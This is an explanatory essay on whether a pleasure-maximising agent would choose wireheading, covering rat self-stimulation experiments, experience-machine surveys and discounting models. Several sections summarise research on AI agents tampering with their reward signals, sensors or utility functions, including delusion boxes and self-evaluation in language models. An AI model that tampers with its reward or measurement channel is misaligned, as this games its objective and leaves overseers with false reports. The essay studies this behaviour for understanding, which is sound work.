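# Would a hedonistic utility maximiser choose wireheading, and how does discounting affect the choice?

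## What are wireheading and a hedonistic utility maximiser?

Wireheading is the direct stimulation or overwriting of one's own reward system, instead of obtaining the things that normally activate it. The idea goes back to an accident at McGill University in Montreal in 1953. James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived as a postdoctoral fellow, aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain and missed. The rat kept returning to the corner of its box where Olds had given it a small shock. Olds then left it unfed for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends. It ran to the spot halfway down one arm where the current came on, and never went on to the food. Olds next used a box with a lever that switched on the current. By his own account, quoted in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*, within about five minutes a rat was stimulating its own brain roughly once every five seconds. Peter Milner,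 a graduate student in the same laboratory, had taught Olds to implant electrodes, and the two published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954).

The word came later, from science fiction. Larry Niven's story "The Organleggers", in which a man dies of addiction to such a current, appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969 and was later published as "Death by Ecstasy", according to SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging* entry. People usually credit that story with the word, but a reader who checked it and reported back in a message-board thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, found only "current addiction" there, and found "wirehead" in Niven's "The Defenseless Dead" of 1973. That evidence is thin, but it makes 1969 an uncertain date for the word, even though the idea was in Niven's work by then.

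### What counts as wireheading

Tomasik (2014) uses "wireheading" for any faking of reward signals. In the talk *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler compares a drug addict and a rat with an electrode to a program whose goal is to find prime numbers. The program counts the primes it finds, but it could raise the count without testing any numbers. In each case, the agent gets a signal that normally accompanies something else (food, a mate, a new prime) without getting that thing.

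An electrode drives the brain's reward circuits with current and bypasses the senses, but it reaches only the cells near its tip. A drug imitates the brain's own transmitters and spreads through the rest of the body. It also runs out. Tyler points out that heroin addicts still need cash, so a drug user has to keep acting in the world to maintain the signal. A program may face none of these limits. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of learning agents, includes a grid world with a special tile. An agent that steps on it can alter its own sensors so that every percept carries the largest reward the software can handle, about 10^16. No brain has a register that anyone can set to its maximum. For a hedonist, though, the most important difference is that the agent need not feel anything.

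In software, an agent can tamper with its reward at more than one point. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats wireheading as interference with the reward function, the code that turns information about the world into a reward. An agent can also leave that code alone and falsify its inputs. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents artificial needs that grew over time, rewarded them for relieving those needs, and added an action that reset the needs to zero. Metoyer distinguishes using this reset, which is wireheading, from "farming", where an agent repeatedly drops and picks up a key because each pick-up relieves a need. The human counterpart of farming would be something like living on cake, since the pleasure still comes from tasting food. Africa and Ting (2025) draw a similar line in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in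 Language Models?*: most reward hacking exploits a measure that works as designed, while wireheading interferes with the measuring itself.

*Defining AI wireheading* (Armstrong, 2019) adds a condition that bears directly on hedonists, which is that the channel the AI manipulates must be meant to measure the goal and not be the goal itself. For example, an AI tasked with raising air pressure wireheads if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, because it has taken control of a narrow channel that was meant to measure the goal. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be terrible, but it would not be wireheading, because the AI would have done more than manipulate a measurement. If the barometer readings had been the true goal all along, Armstrong would not call the AI's behaviour wireheading, because it would be pursuing a correct objective.

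In evolutionary terms, pleasure is like the barometer, a rough measure of how well an animal is doing at feeding, mating and staying alive. But a hedonist's goal is pleasure itself, so an electrode that produces pleasure gives the hedonist what it seeks, even if it makes the animal less likely to survive or reproduce. It is therefore better to define "wireheading" as an act, without assuming that the act is a mistake for the agent that performs it.

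### The hedonistic utility maximiser

A hedonistic utility maximiser ranks its options only by the total pleasure minus pain that it expects from them. Tomasik gives the utility of what he calls a belief-based egoist as a sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount. With felt pleasure in the place of reward, the formula describes the hedonist:

U = h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + γ³h₃ + …

Here hₜ is the pleasure minus pain the agent expects in period t, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the agent cares about later periods. Everything else, such as knowledge, friends and health, counts only for the pleasure it brings.

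Few people are like this, though most enjoy pleasure. Tomasik describes a parent whose utility is their own happiness plus half the happiness of each of two children. Suppose a machine would give the parent 20 extra units of happiness but reduce each child's happiness by 25. The parent's utility would change by 20 − 12.5 − 12.5 = −5, so the parent declines. Tomasik uses this reasoning to explain why people would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies perfectly pleasant illusions. It would satisfy one part of what they care about and neglect the rest. Their refusal is therefore little evidence of what an agent that cares only about its own pleasure would do.

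A learner shaped by a reward signal differs from a hedonistic utility maximiser. A crayfish that keeps getting shocked in one part of its tank learns to avoid that part. Punishment weakens some of its responses and reward strengthens others, so it need not forecast its future pleasure or think of pleasure as its goal. Such a learner can still stumble into wireheading, as in Tomasik's example of a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb for ever. The two are easy to confuse because researchers describe both as maximising reward, but the word describes how the hedonist makes decisions and only roughly where the crayfish's learning tends to lead.

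Then there is the agent that maximises a utility function over the outside world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define it beside a pure reward maximiser, for the simple case of a single action a. Write B(s | a) for the agent's probability that the action leads to state s of the world, and B(r | s) for its probability of then observing reward r. The two agents score the action as follows:

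- reward maximiser: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r
- utility maximiser: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

The reward r appears only in the upper line. Everitt and Hutter's example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose the program expects to win 60% of its games and lose the rest. Playing without tampering is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to either agent. If it could instead rewire its sensor to always report 1, but would then lose the game through neglect, the reward maximiser would value that plan at 1 and the utility maximiser would value it at −1.

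Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, makes the same point about the delusion box, a device in formal models that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, including its reward. Hibbard thinks the box is an exact analogue of the rat's lever for a reward maximiser. Hibbard, a computer scientist, also gives himself as an example of the other kind of agent. He writes that he does not take up methamphetamine because he can foresee that it would stop him valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

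A hedonist is formally a utility maximiser with a utility function that depends only on its own pleasure, which is a state of the world inside the agent's head. It places no value on a reward counter that reads 10^16 if nobody feels anything. Everitt and Hutter remark that their reward maximiser would enter Nozick's machine and their utility maximiser would not. The hedonist seems to resemble the reward maximiser in this respect, but theorems about reward maximisers apply to hedonists only to the extent that reward and felt pleasure rise together.

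### Pleasure, reward signal and learned value

It is easy to assume that they rise together, because people use the word "reward" for several things. Felt pleasure is an experience. A reward signal is the quantity that drives learning in a brain or a program, and it need not involve any feeling. A learned value is an estimate, from past learning, of how much reward a situation or an action will lead to.

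Olds's rat shows why we need a separate term for learned value. After half an hour the experimenter switched off the current, and the rat pressed the lever about seven more times before going to sleep. Those last presses brought no stimulation, and presumably no pleasure from it. The rat kept pressing for a while because of what it had learned about the lever.

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) measured how often rats stepped on a pedal that could deliver current to the brain, but did not measure pleasure. Rats with no rewarding current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and then about five times an hour or fewer. With a rewarding current, they stepped on it 200 or more times an hour from the start. "Reward" in these experiments means that difference in rates. Olds nonetheless took the results to favour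 a hedonistic view of behaviour, on which animals pursue pleasure as well as avoid pain. The rival theory of the time held that animals act only to reduce drives such as hunger. Against it, Olds could cite an early survey in which stimulation had a motivating effect at 47 points in the brain, and rats sought it at 36 of them and avoided it at 11. This is good evidence that rats seek some kinds of brain stimulation, but the pedal counts do not show that they find it pleasant.

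*Wireheading*, an entry on the AI safety researchers' discussion site Alignment Forum, cites some evidence that the methods proposed so far make a person want to continue without making them happy, though it sees no reason why a pleasurable method could not exist. Neuroscientists call the felt pleasure "liking" and the urge to continue "wanting". If an electrode produced only wanting, a reward maximiser would still have reason to press the button, and an agent that acts from habit might press it because it had done so before. A hedonist that understood the device would not press it, because doing so would bring no pleasure.

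Hedonistic maximisers can also differ in whose pleasure they count. An egoist counts only its own, though it may still help a friend if helping is pleasant or brings it more pleasure later. A hedonistic utilitarian gives everyone's pleasure the same weight as its own. The two agree about what is good but can still choose differently about wireheading, because a utilitarian absorbed in its own pleasure no longer helps anyone else. Below, "hedonistic utility maximiser" means the egoist unless the text says otherwise.

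### Discounting and the planning horizon

To add up pleasure at different times, an agent can use a discount function, which gives the weight of pleasure at each delay. The simplest is exponential, which gives pleasure t periods away a weight of γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. The lower γ is, the less patient the agent. Hyperbolic discounting uses a different curve, under which preferences can reverse as a reward comes near. An agent may discount later pleasure because it might not live to enjoy it, or only because it is later, which philosophers call pure time preference.

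Suppose an agent can have 10 units of pleasure now or 15 in five years. The 10 might come from a session with an electrode that does some slow damage, and the 15 from what the agent would enjoy later if it abstained. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per year, the later pleasure is worth 15 × 0.9⁵ = 8.9 today, so the agent takes the 10. With γ = 0.95, it is worth 11.6, and the agent waits. The choice switches at about γ = 0.92, so two agents whose yearly discount factors differ only slightly can choose differently.

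The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent counts consequences. An agent with a three-year horizon takes the 10 even if γ = 1, because the 15 arrives after the horizon. For an agent with no such limit, a γ below 1 has a similar but gradual effect, giving pleasure less weight the later it comes. One unit of pleasure every year for ever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − γ) units in total, which is 10 at γ = 0.9, 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

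A hedonistic utility maximiser might not choose to wirehead, even though its definition seems to imply that it would. The agent ranks whole futures, and a future that includes strong pleasure now may still be poor overall.

An agent's patience may not affect whether it chooses wireheading. Africa and Ting prove a small result to this effect for reward maximisers. They assume that a wireheading action is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most some r below 1. Wireheading for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. One step of honest work, followed by the best possible future, is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Wireheading is therefore better by at least 1 − r, however patient the agent is. Patience can matter only if one of the assumptions fails, for instance because wireheading now damages the body or machine that later pleasure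 depends on.

The wireheading people have observed may not be a utility maximiser's choice. Metoyer's agents learned to find a key and open a door in only 2 of 80 training runs when they had a reset action, compared with 71 of 80 when they didn't. Yet in every layout Metoyer checked, solving this task earned more total reward than any plan that left it unsolved. The best plans found involved pressing the reset once or twice and then going through the door, so a competent maximiser of that reward would have finished the task. If rats at levers and people on drugs resemble these agents, their behaviour is weak evidence about what a hedonist would choose.

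## Would an agent that maximises its own pleasure choose wireheading?

Since the behaviour of rats and drug users is weak evidence here, the case for thinking that a hedonist would wirehead rests mostly on what a hedonist is. It goes like this:

1. The agent ranks its options only by the total pleasure minus pain it expects from them.
2. Stimulating its own reward system gives it more pleasure, hour for hour, than anything else it could do.
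3. The pleasure does not fade, and the agent can keep the stimulation going.
4. The agent does not lose other pleasures worth more than the ones it gains.
5. Therefore, the agent chooses stimulation.

The first premise is conceptual. It defines a hedonistic utility maximiser, so evidence that people are different can't refute it. The step to the conclusion is also conceptual, because an agent that picks whatever ranks highest will pick stimulation if stimulation ranks highest. Premises 2 to 4 are empirical. How much pleasure an electrode gives, whether that pleasure fades, and how stimulation affects the rest of the agent's life all depend on the agent's brain, the device and the circumstances. The agent also has to believe these three premises, because it acts on the pleasure it expects.

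Premise 2, which gets most of the attention, isn't enough by itself. Suppose stimulation gives 10 units of pleasure a year for three years and then kills the agent, while an ordinary life would give 1 unit a year for 40 years. Stimulation is ten times as pleasant while it lasts, but an agent that counts every year equally would decline it because it totals 30 units and the ordinary life totals 40. If the agent could survive five years of stimulation, the total would be 50 and the agent would accept.

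The agent also need not choose between constant wireheading and none. It might do very well by stimulating itself for an hour a day, after it has eaten and earned money for electricity, even if it would do badly by stimulating itself without a break. A maximiser would compare these schedules too, and premise 4 is much easier to satisfy for the modest ones.

### Smart's electrode operator

J. J. C. Smart, a philosopher who defended utilitarianism, considered a modest schedule of this kind in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*. He had read Olds and Milner's work and took the rats' lever-pressing to show that the current gave them pleasure. Later research has cast doubt on that inference. Smart imagined a bald man of the future with several electrodes in his skull, each producing a different pleasure, such as that of sex, eating or drinking. The man works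 a few hours a week and spends many more using a switch to stimulate his brain.

Smart did not like this picture. "Men were made for higher things, one can't help wanting to say", he wrote, but he added that natural selection did not make people for anything. He therefore looked for an objection a hedonist could accept and found one in Jeremy Bentham, who called a pleasure "fecund" if it leads to further pleasures. A hedonist can use this idea to defend poetry against pushpin, a trivial game. A pushpin player will probably get bored, whereas a reader of poetry may enjoy it for life and become more imaginative. Overeating is worse than infecund, because it leaves a person unhealthy and without zest. Perhaps the trouble with the electrode is that its pleasure is infecund.

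Smart doubted this objection. Too much sex or drink may spoil later pleasures, but an electrode might not. It would not cause excessive secretion of hormones, for example, because the current would more or less bypass the body's chemistry. He granted that an operator might enjoy it so much that he neglected everything else, and that the human race might die out if everyone did this. But if a man could do his full share of work, come home to a few hours with the electrodes, and suffer no bad after-effects, Smart thought the pleasure would be so great and so easy to repeat that its lack of fecundity would not matter.

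Suppose an evening of poetry gives 2 units of pleasure now and leads to 3 more later, while an evening with the electrodes gives 10 units now and leads to none later. The poetry is worth 5 units and the electrodes 10. Poetry's fecundity is a reason to prefer it only if the later pleasures are large enough to make up the difference. Smart asked whether a society of electrode operators would be the one we have been striving for, and answered: "Surely the pure hedonist would have to say that it was."

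The mathematician I. J. Good had already used the same experiments against hedonism in a 1962 piece called "A problem for the hedonist". According to a footnote of Smart's, Good thought that the possibility of such a life reduced hedonism to absurdity. That argument works only if hedonism recommends the electrodes, so Good and Smart agree about what a hedonist would do but disagree about whether this is a reason to give up hedonism. Smart did not think arguing could settle the matter. He put it down to an ultimate difference in attitude between people who value certain kinds of enjoyment for their own sake and people who value only the amount.

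Smart offered an explanation of why the operator's life puts people off. The operator would be contented and enjoying himself. Yet we would not be pleased to learn that we had to become operators tomorrow, even if we knew we would be perfectly contented once it started, because we now want other things, such as to write a book or get into a cricket team. Smart had noticed the reverse on a cable car. When he bought the ticket, he knew he would soon regret it, but he would still have been annoyed if the seller had refused him one. So a person can be contented in a state but not at the prospect of it, or vice versa. In Smart's view, calling someone happy partly expresses approval of the prospect of being like them, which is why we hesitate to call the operator happy.

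A pure hedonist has no such reason to hesitate. It might dread the electrodes, and that dread would count against wireheading because it is unpleasant. But 5 units of dread today would not outweigh 10 units of pleasure every evening for years. An agent that still refuses because it wants to get into the cricket team, and would want this even if playing gave it less pleasure, isn't a pure hedonist.

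The weak point in Smart's account is his definition of enjoyment. He borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that enjoying yourself means doing what you want to do and not wanting to do anything else. By that standard, a man who cannot stop pressing a switch and has lost interest in everything else is enjoying himself, whatever he feels. A hedonist who cares about felt pleasure would want to know how the stimulation feels before having the operation.

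### A reward maximiser with a delusion box

Smart's operator knows what the switch does, but an agent that is still learning about its world might only suspect that such a switch exists. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) works out how strong that suspicion must be before a reward maximiser acts on it.

At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise its expected reward over a fixed number of future steps. A delusion box may sit between the agent and the rest of its world. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace every reward with 1.

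Let P(DB) be the probability, according to the agent, that its world contains a delusion box. Let r̄ be the average reward per step that it expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau put a lower limit on the value of trying to use the box and an upper limit on the value of not using it:

- If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward per step is at least P(DB) × 1 + (1 − P(DB)) × 0 = P(DB).
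- If the agent doesn't use the box, it gets r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. Its expected reward per step is at most P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄).

The agent will certainly use the box once the lower limit in the first case is above the upper limit in the second:

P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄)

P(DB) × (2 − r̄) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

For example, if the agent expects an average reward of r̄ = 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it is more than 1/1.5 = 2/3 sure that the box exists. If it expects r̄ = 0.9, it needs to be more than about 91% sure. The number of steps it plans for makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides equally.

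This threshold is cautious because it assumes that an agent that leaves the box alone would get a perfect reward in every world without a box. If the agent expects only 0.5 in those worlds too, then honest behaviour is worth 0.5 either way, and it will try the box as soon as P(DB) is above 1/2. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as necessary. They call their results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, but the algebra is simple and I see no gap in it that would favour honest behaviour.

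The assumptions matter more, because they make premises 2 to 4 of the argument for wireheading true of the delusion box: no reward exceeds 1, the box never wears out, and the agent is immortal and has nothing to lose. The agent can also overwrite its reward without changing its other observations, so it still perceives the world. Ring and Orseau point out that human drug users are worse off. Without the assumption of immortality, the reward maximiser behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The delusion box result applies to a hedonist only if the box also changes what the agent feels.

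Other kinds of agent use the box too. An agent that wants to reach a goal, and judges from its observations whether it has, will program the box to show the goal achieved. An agent that wants to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. But an agent that wants to learn about its world won't use the box, because it can't learn anything from a program that it wrote itself.

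Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a more general way to keep an agent away from the box. The agent first uses its history of actions and observations to infer a model of its environment, and then calculates utility from the state of that model. Write h for the history, q for the most probable model and z for a possible sequence of the model's internal states. The utility of the history is then:

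u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he cares about how they are rather than what he can see. Like the utility maximiser that would not rewire its chess sensor, he would have no reason to wear goggles that always showed him happy dogs while he neglected the real ones. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples rather than a general proof, and he accepts that the designer must know enough about the environment to specify what the agent should care about.

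This remedy would not stop a hedonist from using an electrode. The state a hedonist cares about is its own felt pleasure, and an electrode that really produced pleasure would change that state.

### Judging the future by later goals or present ones

An agent might also rewrite its goals so that it is satisfied with whatever happens. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can do this at any time. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and γ is again the discount factor.

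Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which differ in how they value an action. Write uₜ for the agent's utility function at the present time t, and hₖ for everything that has happened up to a later time k. In each case the sum runs over all k from t onwards:

- hedonistic agent: expected value of Σ γ^(k−t) · uₖ₊₁(hₖ)
- ignorant agent: expected value of Σ γ^(k−t) · uₜ(hₖ), assuming that it will go on choosing actions as it does now
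- realistic agent: expected value of Σ γ^(k−t) · uₜ(hₖ), taking into account that a new utility function would change its later actions

The hedonistic agent evaluates each future event with the utility function it will have at that time, whereas the other two agents use their current one.

Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward each turn. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that γ = 0.9, so that a steady utility of x per turn for ever is worth 10x. Suppose also that good chess earns 0.6 a turn by the original standard, and that the program would earn only 0.1 after the change, because it would no longer have any reason to play well. These figures are invented, but they show how the agents differ:

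| Agent | Value of keeping its goals | Value of rewriting them | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites them |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps them |

The hedonistic agent's choice doesn't depend on the figures. Once it has the new function, it scores the maximum utility of 1 at every step, so no plan can be worth more. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it wrongly expects to play just as well afterwards, so it may ruin itself by accident.

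Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of itself that it creates will also choose optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent is choosing optimally now and considers creating a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. Because every observation has some chance of occurring, the agent's current utility function values this successor strictly less than one that keeps choosing optimally. The agent therefore doesn't create it, and the same reasoning applies to the next version.

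The realistic agent may still wirehead by tampering with its reward. If its original utility function is simply the reward it receives, it won't rewrite that function, but it may hack the chess program so that the reward is always 1. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for this kind of tampering. On the broader definition, rewriting the utility function can count too.

Their hedonistic agent is not quite the same as a hedonistic utility maximiser. Their agent wants its later selves to give high scores, whether or not anyone feels anything. A hedonistic utility maximiser is a realistic agent whose utility function measures its own felt pleasure. It would refuse a change that made it rate everything as perfect while it felt nothing. It would accept an electrode that gave it more pleasure overall, or a change in its tastes that made it blissfully happy to look at a wall.

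An agent's choice about wireheading depends on whether it judges a future by the pleasure it will feel then or by the goals it has now. Smart's reluctant cricketer judges by his present goals, which include playing cricket, so the two standards conflict for him. A hedonist can't face this conflict, because its present goal is future pleasure.

### Why do most people refuse the experience machine?

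People seem to judge by present goals when they consider Nozick's experience machine. In the 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, the machine gives you whatever experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You won't remember having plugged in. Trustworthy aliens run the machines, and everyone else can have one, so you don't need to stay behind to help. If most people would still refuse greater pleasure on these terms, perhaps a sensible hedonist would too.

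Most people do refuse, at least when they read Nozick's own wording. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) chose reality. In a study by Hindriks and Douven that used a shorter version, 71% chose reality.

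According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused in Weijers's survey had not accepted the terms of the thought experiment. They worried, for instance, that the machine might break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people. In the 1974 version, users come out every two years, and 9% of those who refused said roughly that this would be depressing, which is a valid reason for a hedonist to refuse.

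Another possible explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap it for the other. Only about 10% accepted. If people are this reluctant to trade a mug or a chocolate bar, they may be very reluctant to trade the life they have.

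In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard told some students that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 87% of them chose to stay in the machine. He told others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half of them chose to stay. He told a third group only that their real life was not at all like the one they knew, and 59% stayed.

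The Monaco result is the most interesting because those who stayed gave up reality and, apparently, a more pleasant life too. Attachment to the life they knew would explain that choice, but a love of reality or pleasure would not. However, De Brigard had only 24 students in each group. If 12 out of 24 choose to stay, the true proportion could easily be from about 31% to 69%.

Weijers tried to remove the bias without reversing it. In his scenario, a stranger learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine. He must choose one permanently, and readers say which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of 77 students, about 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's version.

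That is a rise of about 40 percentage points, but status quo bias may not account for all of it. Weijers's later slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), divide the rise into three stages. Clearer wording with fewer distractions added 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's life equally between reality and the machine added the last 12. Only the last stage changes the status quo, though choosing for someone else may also weaken a person's attachment to it. The split made a similar difference in an earlier run, where 60% chose the machine for Boris with the split and 48% without the split.

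The philosopher Basil Smith offered a different reading, which Weijers (2019) takes seriously in *There's No Place Like Home*. Someone who leaves the machine in De Brigard's scenario loses every friend and every place they know. It may be rational to want to keep these, and if so there is no bias to explain. Weijers's 2018 slides contain some evidence for this. He offered 140 American adults a permanent place in an experience machine, and 42% said they should accept. When he told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% said so. He had asked both groups to ignore the effects on family and friends, so either they couldn't do this or they valued real relationships for their own sake. A hedonist would have no such reason to stay out, since the machine supplies all the pleasures of friendship.

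De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse. But a survey by Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, suggests that most people care about reality to some extent. Rowland noticed that the machine offered Boris much more pleasure than reality did, so people who chose it for him might value both reality and pleasure but think that this much pleasure mattered more. Rowland rewrote the scenario to make the two lives equally happy and gave it to 81 people online. Of these, 73 (90%) chose the real life for Boris.

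A convinced hedonist should have been indifferent between the two lives, but Rowland's form didn't offer that answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a severe mistake. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their answers, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that choosing reality in this scenario means giving up no pleasure. Someone who was 99% sure that only pleasure matters might still choose the real life, in case reality matters too. The survey is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

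These machines are not much like an electrode, because they replace the whole world and not only how it feels. Hindriks and Douven tested a closer equivalent, a pill that greatly improves how people feel without changing what they perceive. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. So people may be less opposed to wireheading than their refusal of the machine suggests, as long as they can keep their jobs and friends.

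The refusals do show that most people are not hedonistic utility maximisers. Silverstein, a philosopher who defends hedonism, argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality, so even a refusal comes from the pursuit of pleasure. But if he is right, people are more like the crayfish that learns to avoid part of its tank than like a hedonistic utility maximiser. Past pleasure may have taught them to want real friends, and they may still want them when a machine would be more pleasant.

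The refusals are still little evidence of what a true hedonist would do. People who refuse because they want real friends value something besides their own pleasure, like Tomasik's parent, who turned down extra happiness for the children's sake. People who refuse because they dislike change are not maximising anything very consistently. Those who expect the machine to break down, or who dread coming out every two years, may well be thinking as a hedonist would, but they are disputing the empirical premises. A hedonist with the same doubts would refuse too, and would change its mind if shown a machine that worked.

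## How does discounting change the choice?

Even a wireheading machine that works perfectly can shorten its user's life. A hedonist then has to choose between a few years of great pleasure and many years of mild pleasure, and its choice depends on how much weight it gives to the later years.

### When wireheading shortens life

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Ordinary life gives the agent pleasure a each year, and the agent survives from one year to the next with probability s. Wireheading gives a larger pleasure b each year, with survival probability q. Each year of delay multiplies the weight of pleasure by γ and also by the chance of surviving that year. The two lives are then worth:

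- ordinary life: a + aγs + a(γs)² + … = a/(1 − γs)
- wireheading: b + bγq + b(γq)² + … = b/(1 − γq)

If the agent must choose one of them now and for good, it chooses wireheading when the second value is higher:

b(1 − γs) > a(1 − γq)

b − a > γ(bs − aq)

γ < (b − a)/(bs − aq)

The last step assumes that bs is greater than aq, which holds whenever wireheading is at least as dangerous as ordinary life.

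Suppose that a = 1, b = 10, s = 0.98 and q = 0.5. Wireheading is ten times as pleasant as ordinary life, but it kills half of its users each year. An agent that doesn't discount expects 50 years of ordinary life, worth 50 units, or two years of wireheading, worth 20, so it declines. An agent accepts if its γ is below the threshold of 9/9.3, or about 0.968. This takes only mild impatience, since at γ = 0.968 pleasure 20 years away still has just over half the weight of pleasure today, leaving aside the risk of death.

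Discounting can only make a difference if a perfectly patient agent would decline. Setting γ = 1 shows when that happens:

b/a < (1 − q)/(1 − s)

The right-hand side is the yearly risk of death from wireheading divided by the yearly risk in ordinary life, here 0.5/0.02 = 25. Every agent, however patient, would choose an electrode 30 times as pleasant as ordinary life. If the electrode is only ten times as pleasant, patience affects the choice only if wireheading kills more than 20% of its users each year. At a 10% yearly risk, a perfectly patient agent would expect 100 units from wireheading, twice as many as from ordinary life.

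If wireheading is as safe as ordinary life, then q = s and the threshold becomes 1/s. This is never less than 1, so the agent chooses wireheading whatever the value of γ. Africa and Ting found something similar for reward maximisers. Patience made no difference, because their agent lost nothing later by wireheading now.

### Waiting for a safer electrode

The agent might also have a third option, which is to spend ten years making wireheading safe. Suppose it lives an ordinary life during that time, with pleasure 1 and survival 0.98 a year, and afterwards wireheads with pleasure 10 and the same survival of 0.98. This is an ordinary life with 9 extra units a year from the eleventh year onwards, so it is worth:

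(1 + 9(γs)¹⁰)/(1 − γs)

The three options compare as follows:

| γ | Ordinary life | Wirehead now | Prepare, then wirehead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.6 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.90 | 8.5 | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| 0.95 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 78.3 |
| 0.97 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 130 |
| 1.00 | 50 | 20 | 418 |

Preparing first is better than wireheading immediately when γ is above about 0.864. It is also better than ordinary life at every γ above 0, because the first ten years are the same and the later ones are better. In this case, the agent wireheads however patient it is, and its patience only affects when.

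An agent patient enough to refuse the dangerous electrode is usually patient enough to work towards a safe one, and this doesn't depend very much on the preparation being painless. Suppose the ten years of work bring no pleasure at all. An agent at the threshold of 0.968 values ordinary life and immediate wireheading at about 19 units each, but values ten joyless years followed by safe wireheading at about 114. Even if the project had only an 8% chance of success, and failure meant returning to ordinary life, it would be roughly as good as never trying.

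A patient hedonist therefore has good reason to abstain for life only if it thinks it will almost certainly never be able to wirehead safely. That is a much stronger belief than the belief that wireheading would be dangerous today.

### Impatience or risk?

In this model, γ stands for pure time preference alone and is separate from s, although the two are easy to confuse. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions that exponential discounting, which it calls geometric, can be justified by supposing that an agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and doesn't care about anything afterwards. On that reading, γ already includes the risk of death, so multiplying by s as well would count the risk twice. Whether pure time preference is reasonable is partly an ethical question, and it matters more when other people's pleasure is at stake.

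Two agents can look equally impatient for different reasons. Suppose the first has no pure time preference but lives in a war zone, where it has a 10% chance of dying each year. The second lives somewhere safe, with a 2% chance, but has a γ of about 0.918. Both give next year's pleasure a weight of about 0.9 (for the second, 0.918 × 0.98) and value ordinary life at 10 units. Both would accept the electrode that kills half its users each year, since it is worth 20 units to the first and 18.5 to the second.

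If the first agent leaves the war zone and its yearly risk of death falls to 2%, its ordinary life becomes worth 50 units and it refuses the electrode. Greater safety wouldn't change the second agent's choice, because it would value its ordinary life at only 12.3 units even if that life could never end. A change in risk can therefore distinguish the two agents, since discounting for risk should fall with the risk, while pure time preference should stay the same.

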